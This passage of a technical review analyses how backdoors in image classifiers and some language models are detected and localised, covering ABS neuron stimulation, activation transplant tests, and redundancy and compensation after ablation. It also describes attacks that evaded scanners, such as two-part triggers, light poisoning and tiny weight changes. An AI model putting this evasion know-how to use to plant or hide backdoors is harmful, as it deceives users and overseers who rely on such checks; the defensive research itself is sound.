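|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 80% | 90% | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 80% | 90% | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer ResNet | 60% | 90% | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 60% | 90% | 3.7 |
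| German traffic signs, Network in Network | 33% | 97% | 5.8 |
| German traffic signs, VGG | 65% | 95% | 4.9 |
| German traffic signs, 110-layer ResNet | 53% | 93% | 3.9 |
| German traffic signs, LeNet | none tested | 100% | 4.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 20% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Faces, VGG | 10% | 100% | 8.0 |
| Age, small convolutional network | 38% | 100% | 7.0 |
| US traffic signs, Fast R-CNN | 5% | 77% | 6.0 |

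The separation is good in every row, although narrower for the first two networks. With one picture per class, CIFAR-10 leaves only about seven pictures for testing a patch, so a ten-point gap there is weak evidence.

Patches built from the neurons that Liu and colleagues counted as compromised also had much larger effects than patches built from other candidates. In the Network in Network models on CIFAR-10, patches from the compromised neurons raised the candidate's activation by about 102 times its original value, and the highest class score rose from 10.0 to 113.2. Patches from the other candidates raised the activation by at most 7.6 times, and the highest score rose from 9.2 to 17.8. This supports the idea that most ordinary candidates peak at activation levels that a picture cannot produce.

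The starting picture matters as well. In one test, Liu and colleagues gave ABS artificial pictures instead of real ones, optimised to get high scores for each class. Three of the 23 backdoored networks then had a REASR below 80%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the artificial pictures' very high class scores, and so larger margins, which the patches could not always overcome.

### What the neuron counts mean

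Liu and colleagues called a neuron compromised if its REASR was within five points of the best among the ten candidates. In a network where the best patch works, the patches built from the other compromised neurons must therefore work nearly as well. This largely explains why they found that a patch built from any one of the compromised neurons worked reliably. The averages of 2.0 to 8.0 compromised neurons also depend on this rule, so they may not estimate how many neurons can set off a backdoor.

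The count cannot exceed ten, because ABS searched for triggers from only ten neurons. The face networks' average of 8.0 is close enough to this ceiling that the true number could be much larger. The five-point cutoff also excludes a neuron whose patch works on 94% of pictures if another neuron's patch works on all of them. Because the cutoff is relative to the best-scoring neuron, even a clean network would have at least one "compromised" neuron.

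Other settings and search methods could change the number. Another implementation of ABS, in TrojanVision, uses 20 top candidate neurons by default, according to its *model_inspection* documentation. Eiermann (2024), in *Improving neural network trojan detection via network abstraction*, grouped neurons with similar behaviour and stimulated only one from each group. On traffic-sign networks with the same backdoors, this method found up to 59% more compromised neurons than ordinary ABS, possibly because near-duplicates no longer took up several places on the list of candidates.

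The word "neuron" is also ambiguous. When Liu and colleagues describe convolutional layers, they count each position in a feature map as a separate neuron, so a layer with 512 channels of 4 by 4 has 8,192 neurons. The instructions published with their code do not specify whether the program stimulates one position or the whole map. If it stimulates single positions, five compromised neurons might all belong to one channel.

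Stimulating one position instead of a whole channel also changes the strength of the stimulation. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet with 4 by 4 maps, raising one position by 16 has the same effect on the class scores as raising the whole map by 1. A single position may therefore need an activation far beyond its natural range to match the effect of a small increase across the channel.

ABS also draws its candidates from the whole network, not just one layer. If a neuron in the tenth layer drives one in the twelfth, both can be compromised even though they lie on the same route from the trigger to the label. For these reasons, the counts cannot be compared with the number of channels a researcher has to prune.

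The ABS experiments also don't show that each compromised neuron is sufficient alone. The patches that ABS built closely resembled the real triggers, so each patch probably activated the other compromised neurons too. When Liu and colleagues searched from all the compromised neurons at once in 15 networks, the patches looked no better than those from a single neuron. This would be expected if a search from any one compromised neuron leads to the same trigger.

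### Clean networks with trigger-like features

Some clean CIFAR-10 networks scored 80% even though they had no backdoor. Some of the high-scoring patches looked like deer antlers. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and some networks had learned to associate antlers with the label "deer" so strongly that they classified pictures of other things as deer when antlers were added. Only two of the 20 clean VGG networks reached 80%, and most were below 65%.

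Although no attacker was involved, the activation claim may be true of the neurons behind these patches, even at natural levels of activation, because a real pattern in the picture can activate them strongly enough to produce "deer".

The problem gets worse when the trigger only has to work on one class, because changing the labels of pictures from a single class is easier than changing the labels of all pictures. Liu and colleagues also tested backdoors that turn each class into the next, with a separate trigger for each. ABS detected nine of the ten triggers, but it also gave the label "deer" a REASR of 100% in a clean network, again with a patch that resembled antlers.

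It is also easier when there are few labels. Liu and colleagues scanned 30 networks from a public collection without knowing whether any had a backdoor. One age classifier stood out because a patch made it assign 88.1% of test pictures to ages 25 to 32, while the next highest age classifier scored 57%. A gender classifier assigned 85.9% of patched pictures to "female", but the other gender classifiers scored between 55% and 83%, so its score was hardly unusual.

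Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the reconstructed pattern appears in ordinary pictures of the target class. For example, antlers would appear in pictures of deer, but a yellow square would not appear in pictures of airplanes. Their full detection rule also computes REASR for 100 random neurons in the same network and looks for candidates that are outliers by comparison. This controls for networks in which almost any neuron yields a fairly successful patch, but a neuron that responds to antlers could still be an outlier.

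### Backdoors that depend on several neurons

ABS can also miss a real backdoor. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, trained a CIFAR-10 network whose trigger was a yellow triangle together with a red square. The attack succeeded on 99.9% of triggered pictures, with a clean accuracy of 87.71%, but ABS did not detect it. They attribute the failure to ABS's assumption that one neuron can set off the backdoor by itself.

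A trigger with two parts does not necessarily need two neurons. Suppose the trigger is a triangle and a square, neuron $a$ responds to the triangle and neuron $b$ to the square, each with an activation of 10, and a unit in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-15)$. This unit has an activation of 5 when both shapes are present and 0 when only one is. Neither $a$ nor $b$ is sufficient at its natural level, but the unit that combines them might be sufficient alone.

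If stimulation is unlimited, raising $a$ to 20 while $b$ stays at zero also gives the combining unit an activation of 5. ABS could therefore select $a$ as a candidate and then reject it, because a triangle cannot drive $a$ above 10. Veldanda and Garg report that ABS failed but do not report the stimulation curves or REASR, so it is unclear whether ABS failed to find a candidate or failed to build a trigger from one.

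Liu and colleagues excluded triggers that work only in combination from the attacks that ABS was meant to detect. They respond to the general objection by saying that ABS could stimulate several neurons together, given a way to guess which ones interact. Their experiment with all the compromised neurons does not answer the objection, because it changed the search for a patch but not the choice of candidates, and one neuron was already enough in those networks.

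Three attacks that they designed to evade ABS provided a better test. During training, the attacks penalised large differences between neurons in the same layer, or large changes in activation when the trigger appeared, so that the backdoor would have to spread over many neurons. They strengthened the penalty until it had lowered clean accuracy by about three points or had almost nothing left to reduce. The attacks still succeeded on every triggered picture. ABS detected all of these networks, but it had to search from the top 40 candidate neurons instead of the top ten. The penalties therefore made a useful neuron harder to find but did not eliminate it.

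#### Failures with ordinary triggers

Failures on simple patch backdoors are more troubling for the one-neuron assumption. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran the published ABS code on two architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. Their trigger was a patch covering 3.5% of the image. They poisoned 1.5%, 11% or 50% of the training images, and every backdoor had an attack success rate above 99%.

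At 11% and 1.5% poisoning, REASR was below the code's detection threshold of 88% and about the same as in clean networks. Only the networks with 50% poisoning gave results similar to the original ones. Liu and colleagues had used rates of 1%, 9% and 50% but reported one score for all three, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that this score may have been the best of the three.

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues started from a clean network and retrained it with poisoned pictures, while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. Half of the pictures were poisoned, which should have made the backdoor easy for ABS to detect. The attacks succeeded on at least 99.78% of triggered pictures, yet the highest REASR hardly differed from that of the clean networks:

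| Network | Clean | Backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet | 21.24% | 21.76% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 57.67% | 56.03% |
| Traffic signs, 18-layer ResNet | 8.56% | 9.58% |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 32.68% | 31.16% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that lighter poisoning and small weight changes spread a backdoor over many neurons, and that the one-neuron assumption rarely holds in practice. The first claim is a reasonable guess, because many small changes can add up to a large change in a class score without any one neuron being decisive, as in the ten-channel example.

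But REASR can also be low when a sufficient neuron exists and the search for a patch fails, so it does not measure how many neurons a backdoor uses. In Liu and colleagues' tests, limiting the mask to 2% of the picture lowered REASR from 100% to 8% for a trigger that covered 6%, although the type of backdoor was the same. The patches in the later study were small enough that the size limit probably did not cause the low REASR, but other settings could have. To test the explanation directly, Qiu and colleagues would have needed to set single neurons to their triggered activations and count the labels that changed.

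*Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 dissertation by ABS's lead author, presents ABS and a new, separate method for detecting complicated triggers.

### Amplifying the trigger neurons in BadNets

An older form of stimulation is the experiment in which Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger neurons of their US traffic-sign network by multiplying the neurons' input weights. They wanted the backdoor to survive when a user kept the convolutional layers and trained new fully connected layers on clean Swedish signs. The full results cover seven strengths of amplification:

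| Factor | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, triggered signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

When the US network had no backdoor, the Swedish network classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of triggered signs correctly. The sticker itself therefore accounts for only about 2.5 points of the drop in accuracy, and the backdoor causes the rest. The extra accuracy lost to the trigger more than doubles by the time the amplification factor reaches 50. It then levels off, because further amplification lowers accuracy on clean and triggered signs about equally.

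This bears more on the activation claim than on the removal claim, but it does not test sufficiency directly. To do that, Gu and colleagues would have needed to show the network clean signs while setting the same neurons to the levels they reach when the trigger is present. Amplifying other neurons by the same factor would also have shown how much of the damage was specific to the trigger neurons.

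The amplified activations were also far outside the natural range. If a neuron is silent on clean pictures and its activation grows in proportion to its input weights, a factor of $k$ corresponds to a dose of $2k-1$ on the scale used for ablation. A factor of 10 therefore gives a dose of 19, compared with 1 for the ordinary trigger.

The neurons may have a different effect in the Swedish network than in the original one. If a trigger neuron is silent on all the clean Swedish signs, its new outgoing weights stay close to their random starting values, so its activity would push the class scores in arbitrary directions. That is enough for an attacker who wants any wrong label, but an attacker who wants a specific label would need the later layers to connect the neurons to it.

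## Transplanting triggered activations into clean images

Stimulating a neuron can push it to a level that no image would produce. A researcher who has the trigger can avoid this by copying activations from a triggered image into the network's run on a clean one, because the copied values are ones the trigger produces.

Copying also makes it practical to test many channels together. With stimulation, the researcher has to choose a level for each channel, and ten possible levels for each of twelve channels give a trillion combinations. A transplant sets each channel to its triggered values, which are higher for dormant channels and lower for suppressed ones, and keeps the channel's spatial pattern, such as a peak in the corner where the patch is.

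In the triangle-and-square example, stimulating the triangle's neuron $a$ at 20 activated the combining unit even without the square. A transplant sets $a$ to 10, the level the triangle produces, and the combining unit correctly stays inactive.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer and a set of channels $S$ in it.
2. Run a triggered picture, such as a patched truck, through the network and save the activations of $S$ at every position.
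3. Run a different clean picture, such as a cat, as far as the chosen layer.
4. Overwrite the cat's activations in $S$ with the saved ones, leave the other channels alone, and run the remaining layers.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of pictures from non-target classes, and record how often the target label appears.

The definition of $A(S)$ uses the clean copy of the same picture. Using a different picture also tests whether the activations work regardless of what else the picture shows, but the copied channels then carry information about the truck as well as the patch. The researcher should therefore repeat the transplant with activations from the same truck without the patch. If "airplane" appears just as often, the patch is not responsible.

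Copying the whole layer has to reproduce the label the network gave the triggered image, which is a useful check on the code. When only some channels are copied, each copied value is realistic, but no image produces this exact mixture of triggered and clean channels, so later layers may still respond in unusual ways.

### The reverse transplant and activation patching

The removal test swaps the roles of the two runs. The researcher saves the activations of $S$ on a clean picture, inserts them into the run on a triggered picture, and records how often the target label still appears. If the clean picture is the untriggered copy of the triggered one, this is counterfactual ablation, and the result is $R(S)$.

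Researchers who study language models call both procedures activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of copying activations from the prompt "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", to see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. In their terms, denoising copies activations from the prompt that produces the behaviour under study into a run on the other prompt, to test whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations in the opposite direction, to test whether the ones they replace are necessary to maintain it.

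These names are confusing for backdoors because the behaviour under study is the attack. Inserting triggered activations into a clean picture counts as denoising, even though it makes the activations less clean.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. This follows from $R(S) = A(N \setminus S)$, because the activation test measures what $S$ can do, while the removal test measures what the other channels can do.

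The results also depend on where a unit is in the network. In the triangle-and-square example, suppose the combining unit's triggered activation of 5 is enough to produce the target label, and that neurons $a$ and $b$ affect the label only through this unit.

| Unit transplanted | Triggered value into clean picture | Clean value into triggered picture |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ (triangle) | no effect | attack fails |
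| $b$ (square) | no effect | attack fails |
| Combining unit | target label | attack fails |

The removal test identifies all three units, while the activation test identifies only the combining unit. That unit is sufficient because its copied value was already computed from the outputs of $a$ and $b$ on the triggered image. A set of units late in the network can therefore be sufficient even when many earlier units are necessary.

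*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises this to circuits made of AND, OR and ADDER gates. It proves that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, denoising does the reverse, and both recover complete ADDER gates. This is another reason to measure class scores as well as labels for backdoor channels whose contributions add up.

Combining the two measurements into one number hides these differences. Kadir and colleagues ranked language model components by the sum of their necessity and sufficiency scores. A component that scores 4 for necessity and 0 for sufficiency therefore ranks the same as one that scores 2 for each, although only the second has any effect when transplanted into the control prompt.

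### Searching for a set that works in both directions

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) requires a set of channels to pass both tests. The method is meant to reduce false alarms from scanners such as ABS, which can mistake a natural feature like deer antlers for a planted trigger.

The method takes clean pictures and copies of them with a candidate trigger, and searches for the smallest mask $M$ over the channels of one layer that meets two conditions. Copying the masked channels from the triggered pictures into the clean ones must produce the target label, and copying them in the other direction must restore the original label. The search starts with every channel in the mask and shrinks it by gradient descent, with a large penalty whenever either condition fails. Mask values between 0 and 1 mix the clean and triggered activations, so the mask's size is not a simple count of channels.

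Liu and colleagues argue that a search in one direction can miss features of the original class that the trigger suppresses. In one clean network, they found that the one-way masks for a trigger and for real pictures of the target class shared only one entry, while the two-way masks shared many.

A one-way transplant can include suppressed channels, but the smallest sufficient set may not need them. With a margin of 4, the dormant channel that adds 6.8 to the airplane score and the suppressed channel that adds 4.5 are each sufficient alone. A one-way search can therefore stop at either one, and different searches may stop at different ones. Restoring the original label requires resetting both, so a two-way search returns both.

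EX-RAY decides whether a trigger is natural by comparing its mask with the mask that separates the original class from real pictures of the target class. A large overlap suggests a natural feature. On 828 networks from the second round of the TrojAI competition, with patch triggers, ABS alone was right 71.0% of the time. The one-way versions of EX-RAY raised this to 83.3% and 82.4%, and the two-way version to 88.3%. In five other TrojAI comparisons, the two-way version beat the better one-way version by only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

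These figures measure how well the masks separate planted triggers from natural ones, not how many channels a backdoor needs. A two-way search would also overstate the number needed to produce the label. In the ten-channel example with a margin of 7, it would return seven channels, although four are sufficient.

### UNICORN's compromised and benign activations

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) report the transplant result most relevant to the activation claim in *UNICORN*, which describes a method for reconstructing unknown triggers. They call the network up to its last convolutional layer $h$ and the rest $g$. They split that layer's activations into a compromised part, which responds strongly to the trigger, and a benign part, which responds to the rest of the image. They hypothesize that once the compromised part is close to its triggered value, the network gives the target label whatever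 the benign part contains.

The method turns this hypothesis into a requirement on the trigger it is reconstructing. It learns a mask $m$ that selects the compromised activations, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \mathcal{L}\big(g(A_c, A_b),\, y_t\big) + \lVert m \rVert ,$$

where

$$A_c = m \odot h(\tilde x), \qquad A_b = (1-m)\odot h(x') .$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a picture with the reconstructed trigger, $x'$ is a different picture without it, $y_t$ is the target label, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The method transplants the masked activations from $\tilde x$ into $x'$, and the loss is low when the result gets the target label. The second term keeps the mask small, and by default the method limits it to 10% of the representation.

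In a layer with 512 channels of 4 by 4 positions, 10% is about 819 of the 8,192 positions. A mask of that size covers about 51 channels if it selects whole channels, but it could include at least one position from every channel if it selects positions individually.

Wang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with a yellow 3×3-pixel patch as the trigger. They computed the compromised activations and combined them with benign activations from 100 randomly chosen clean images. The network gave the target label 95.32% of the time.

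This is good evidence that the selected activations are sufficient at levels the trigger produces. The test is also demanding, because the other activations came from pictures containing evidence for other classes. The result would be more informative with two controls: the same mask with activations from untriggered pictures, and random masks of the same size. The random sample may also have included pictures from the target class, which would probably have received the target label anyway.

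The test does not show that the set is minimal. The 10% limit is a setting of the search, and Wang and colleagues do not report the mask's size in this test. Even a mask at the limit could contain many activations that the attack does not need.

It also does not show that removing the set would stop the attack. Suppose the mask selects five of the ten example channels. They add 10, which exceeds the margin of 7, so the transplant succeeds. But the other five channels also add 10, so the attack would still work without the selected ones. To test removal, Wang and colleagues would have had to replace the masked activations on triggered pictures with clean values. Joshi and colleagues see the same limit in activation patching generally.

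The hypothesis was useful for reconstructing triggers. Across eight attacks on another type of network, adding the requirement raised the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers from about 65% to 94%. This shows that the requirement steers the search towards patterns that work, but it doesn't test which activations the original trigger needs.

### The keep-only test

A transplant leaves the channels outside $S$ at their normal clean values. A keep-only test runs the network on a triggered picture, ablates everything outside $S$, and checks whether the target label still appears. Miller and colleagues distinguish the two for circuits in language models. Patching a circuit's activations into another run still lets information from the original input travel through other connections, whereas ablating everything outside the circuit lets information about the input travel only through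 the circuit.

Within a single layer, the keep-only test is identical to the transplant if the researcher replaces the other channels with their values on the clean copy. If the researcher uses zeros or means instead, the keep-only test supports a different claim.

That claim is stricter because the set must include everything the attack depends on, even channels that the trigger does not change. Suppose channel $a$ rises from 0 to 10 when the trigger appears, channel $e$ is 10 on every picture, and a unit in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+e-15)$. Transplanting $a$ into a clean picture raises this unit's activation to 5, so $a$ may be sufficient. If the researcher keeps only $a$ and sets $e$ to zero, the unit outputs 0. A transplant cannot reveal this dependence on $e$, because $e$ has the same value in both runs. Mean ablation would miss it too, since the mean of $e$ is 10.

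A keep-only test is also stricter than a transplant when the tested units span several layers. The kept units must include a complete route from the trigger to the label, because the later units compute their values from the earlier ones, whereas a transplant only needs to supply the right values at one stage of that route.

In another respect, keep-only is easier to pass, because silencing the other channels also removes the evidence for the correct class.

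In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found this effect in a small model that predicts missing amino acids in protein sequences. The model has a circuit that predicts methionine, the usual first amino acid of a protein. When they isolated this circuit, it predicted methionine at the start of a sequence more strongly than the full model did. But it also predicted methionine at 41% of the internal positions they tested, compared with 0% for the full model, because the competing circuits were gone. When they copied the activations of the circuit's main component into sequences that repeated a single other amino acid, the model never switched to methionine.

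A backdoor study that uses keep-only should therefore run the same ablated network on clean pictures. If the network labels them "airplane" too, the ablation has created a default label, and the triggered result is little evidence about the set.

### Recent transplant tests on vision models

Two 2026 studies of backdoored image classifiers used a related method. They added the trigger's average effect on a whole layer to the activations of clean images, rather than copying a chosen set of channels.

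In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between triggered and clean activations in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger. They then added increasing amounts of this difference to the activations of 100 correctly classified clean pictures. The average probability of the target label was about 7% with nothing added, about 90% with 0.6 of the difference added, and close to 100% with all of it added.

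The average shift is therefore sufficient, so the attack does not depend on details that vary between triggered pictures. The high probability at 0.6 also suggests that the trigger has more effect than most pictures require, in which case several different sets of channels could each be sufficient. But because the experiment moves every channel at once, it cannot show which channels matter or how many.

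In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and subtracting the average shift. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, called tokens. In 33 backdoored transformers, adding the shift to all the tokens of clean pictures at one layer produced the target label 93.7% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered pictures restored the original label only 53.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% without the intervention.

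Part of this gap may come from how the tests are scored. A triggered picture that moves to a third class counts as a failure in the second test, even though the attack has failed. The trigger's effect also varies between pictures, so subtracting the average effect can remove too little or too much.

Karayalçin and colleagues also changed the weights so that no layer could write along the backdoor direction. This cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoor therefore depended on this direction, even though subtraction at one layer had given poor recovery.

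*BadEngram* (2026) tested transplants in both directions in a language model with a backdoor in a memory component that retrieves stored values. Replacing the memory outputs at the trigger with their clean counterparts reduced ASR to 0.08%. Transplanting all the attacked memory outputs into a version of the model without the backdoor reproduced the original ASR of 96.6%. Using a clean model strengthens the evidence for sufficiency, because no other backdoored component could have contributed. The same test on an image classifier would need a clean network whose channels have the same meanings as those of the backdoored network, but channels generally would not match in this way between two separately trained networks.

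## Redundant channels and compensation after ablation

If a backdoor still works after an ablation, the ablated channels may simply have had nothing to do with it. But the attack can also survive the loss of channels that were part of the backdoor, for four reasons:

- Spare channels: other channels were already responding to the trigger, and they are enough without the ablated ones.
- A large lead: the target label's score was so far ahead that losing part of it does not change the label.
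- Compensation: units in later layers contribute more to the target label than they did before the ablation.
- Relearning: someone trained the network further, and the backdoor came back.

Relearning is the easiest to exclude, because it requires a change in the weights and a researcher can measure ASR before any further training. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that repaired classifiers regained their backdoors within a few epochs (passes through the training data) of further tuning. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports the same weakness in most of the defences it tested. Networks also relearn ordinary skills quickly. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), image classifiers that had lost 25% of the filters in one layer came within a percentage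 point of their original accuracy after one epoch.

Spare channels and a large lead often occur together. In the ten-channel example, the channels add 20 against a margin of 7, so the attack still works after any six are ablated. But a large lead does not require spare channels. Suppose a single channel adds all 20, and the researcher replaces its activation with its mean over a set of inputs, half of which contain the trigger. The channel still adds 10, which exceeds the margin, so the attack works even though no other channel responds to the trigger.

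Class scores help distinguish redundancy from compensation. If the target class's score falls by exactly the amount the ablated channels were adding, the other units contribute as much as before, and the attack survived because their contribution was enough. If the score falls by less, later layers have responded to the ablation.

Whether a network can compensate for an ablation also depends on the layer. Channels in the same layer get their inputs from earlier layers, so ablating one cannot change the activations of the others, and any compensation has to come from later layers. A ResNet's last convolutional layer is followed only by an average and a weighted sum, so compensation cannot explain why an attack survives an ablation there.

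### Why testing one channel at a time misses redundancy

Ablating channels one at a time tests whether each is necessary by itself, and with enough redundancy, none is. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this problem affects every method that tests components individually when several causes may be present. It discusses two forms. In overdetermination, several causes are each sufficient, as with Pearl's two marksmen. In preemption, one cause prevents another from acting, and the blocked cause becomes visible only after the researcher ablates the active one.

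Preemption is easy to build from ReLUs. Suppose two channels in the same layer, $a$ and $t$, are zero on clean pictures, and the trigger raises $a$ to 8 and $t$ to 6. In the next layer, one unit copies $a$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-a)$. Both units add their activation to the airplane score relative to the correct class, and together they must add more than 5 to change the prediction to airplane.

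| Ablated | Unit copying $a$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-a)$ | Total | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 8 | works |
| $t$ | 8 | 0 | 8 | works |
| $a$ | 0 | 6 | 6 | works |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | fails |

Ablating $t$ alone does not even change the score. Ablating $a$ removes 8 from the score, but the second unit compensates by switching on and adding 6.

Compensation can keep a backdoor working only if some information about the trigger still reaches later layers. In this example, the second unit can keep the attack working only because $t$ still responds to the trigger. If the researcher returned every channel in the layer to its clean value, and no connection bypassed the layer, later layers would get the same input as on a clean picture.

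Channels that respond alike are not always substitutes for one another. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) study why very wide image classifiers are no less accurate than narrower ones. They call a unit prunable if removing it hardly changes the network's output, and redundant if its activity is a linear combination of other units' activity. They show by construction that a network can have more prunable units without having more redundant ones, and vice versa.

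Suppose the trigger raises two channels to 1, and their weights for the target class are $+11$ and $-9$. Together they add 2 to the class's score. Ablating only the first channel changes this contribution to $-9$, and ablating only the second changes it to $+11$. The channels carry identical information, but neither can replace the other. Finding forty channels with the same response to the trigger therefore does not show that 39 of them are spare.

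Casper and colleagues also trained ResNet and Inception classifiers of different widths on ImageNet. As the networks got wider, redundancy grew about as fast as the networks did, and prunability grew much faster. Casper and colleagues did not test backdoors, but if this pattern also applies to the channels that respond to a trigger, a backdoor should survive more deletions in a wide network than in a narrow one.

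They point out that units may be prunable individually but not together. Finding the largest set that can be removed without changing more than a given share of labels is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They ablated random sets instead, which measures a network's average robustness but can miss a small set that the attack depends on.

### The Hydra effect in language models

The most detailed evidence of compensation comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts.

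One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely next word. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of an input they use.

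When one attention layer was ablated, later layers offset part of the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost score. A middle layer with a direct effect of 10 would therefore seem to have an effect of only 3.

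The model McGrath and colleagues studied compensates for ablation even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. Dropout had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would have a similar effect to dropout, but they did not test this.

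Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on general text. Models of several families and sizes compensated for the missing head, but the compensation was generally incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the models overcompensated and did better without the head.

They attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to layer normalization, which divides the model's running total by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes this total smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If $z$ is the original score of the correct word, $\Delta d$ the change in the head's direct effect, and $r$ the old divisor divided by the new one, the score changes by

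$$\Delta z = (r-1)\,z + r\,\Delta d .$$

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating it shrinks the divisor enough to make $r = 1.02$. The score then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, even though no later unit has responded.

### Counterweights that were already active

Compensation sounds like a reaction to damage, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it is the release of opposition that was already there. In each of their four language models, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right true-or-false verdict. The 68 of 81 later units that responded clearly to the dose on these neurons followed a linear law:

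$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose, $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of unit $r$'s contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because it works against the core neurons' signal, and a unit with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the signal on. They found 52 counterweights and 16 relays.

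A counterweight with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$ contributes $-1$ in the intact model, where the dose is $+1$. Removing the core neurons' signal (a dose of 0) raises its contribution to 0.5, and reversing the signal (a dose of $-1$) raises it to 2. Its slope is the same in all three cases, and it was already lowering the score in the intact model. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models might wrongly conclude that the unit had started to help because the core neurons were gone.

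The straight lines are good evidence for this account, because a backup that switched on only after a large loss would give a bent line. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-a)$, for example, would stay at zero as the dose on $a$ fell from $+1$ to $+0.5$, and only then start to rise. The slopes also seem to come from the networks' wiring, since units whose input weights were better aligned with the core neurons' output had steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73).

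Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promoted or suppressed words such as "true" and "lie", so their ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence of the ratio in language models generally. In a separate check on GPT-2 Small, they tested ten attention heads in a known circuit. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

They also found that layer normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, much less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest. The two figures concern different tasks and kinds of units, so both could be right.

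### What carries over to convolutional classifiers

The convolutional classifiers used in most backdoor experiments have batch normalization, whose statistics are fixed at test time, so removing some channels should not change how the network scales the others, as it can with layer normalization. This holds only if the network is in evaluation mode. In training mode, the network recalculates these statistics, which could offset part of the ablation.

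Later layers can still respond nonlinearly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-a)$ does, and they can also contain channels that offset earlier ones. Suppose a channel adds 8 to the airplane score but also activates a later channel that subtracts 3. Ablating the first channel removes both effects, so the score falls by 5 instead of 8. By the measure used for language models, this counts as restoring 3 of the 8 lost points. It doesn't make the attack more robust, because the two channels together contributed 5 before the ablation and contribute nothing after it.

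Compensation is fairly easy to measure in a ResNet because each class score is an exact sum over the channels of the last convolutional layer. A researcher can calculate how much each of these final channels adds to the target class's score, relative to the correct class's, before and after ablating channels in an earlier layer. A final channel that adds more after the ablation is compensating, while one that adds the same amount is at most redundant. No published study appears to report this test for a backdoored convolutional classifier, but two studies of other vision models give some indirect evidence.

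Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a vision transformer trained to match images with text. When they replaced the activations of all neurons in its ninth layer with their means and let later layers respond, accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. When they averaged out only the neurons' contribution to the output through later attention layers, accuracy was 29.6%. The narrower intervention reduced accuracy more, which they attribute to compensation in the first experiment. But the two interventions also remove different things, so the gap of 22.7 points does not measure compensation alone. Layer normalization, which vision transformers also use, may account for part of the gap.

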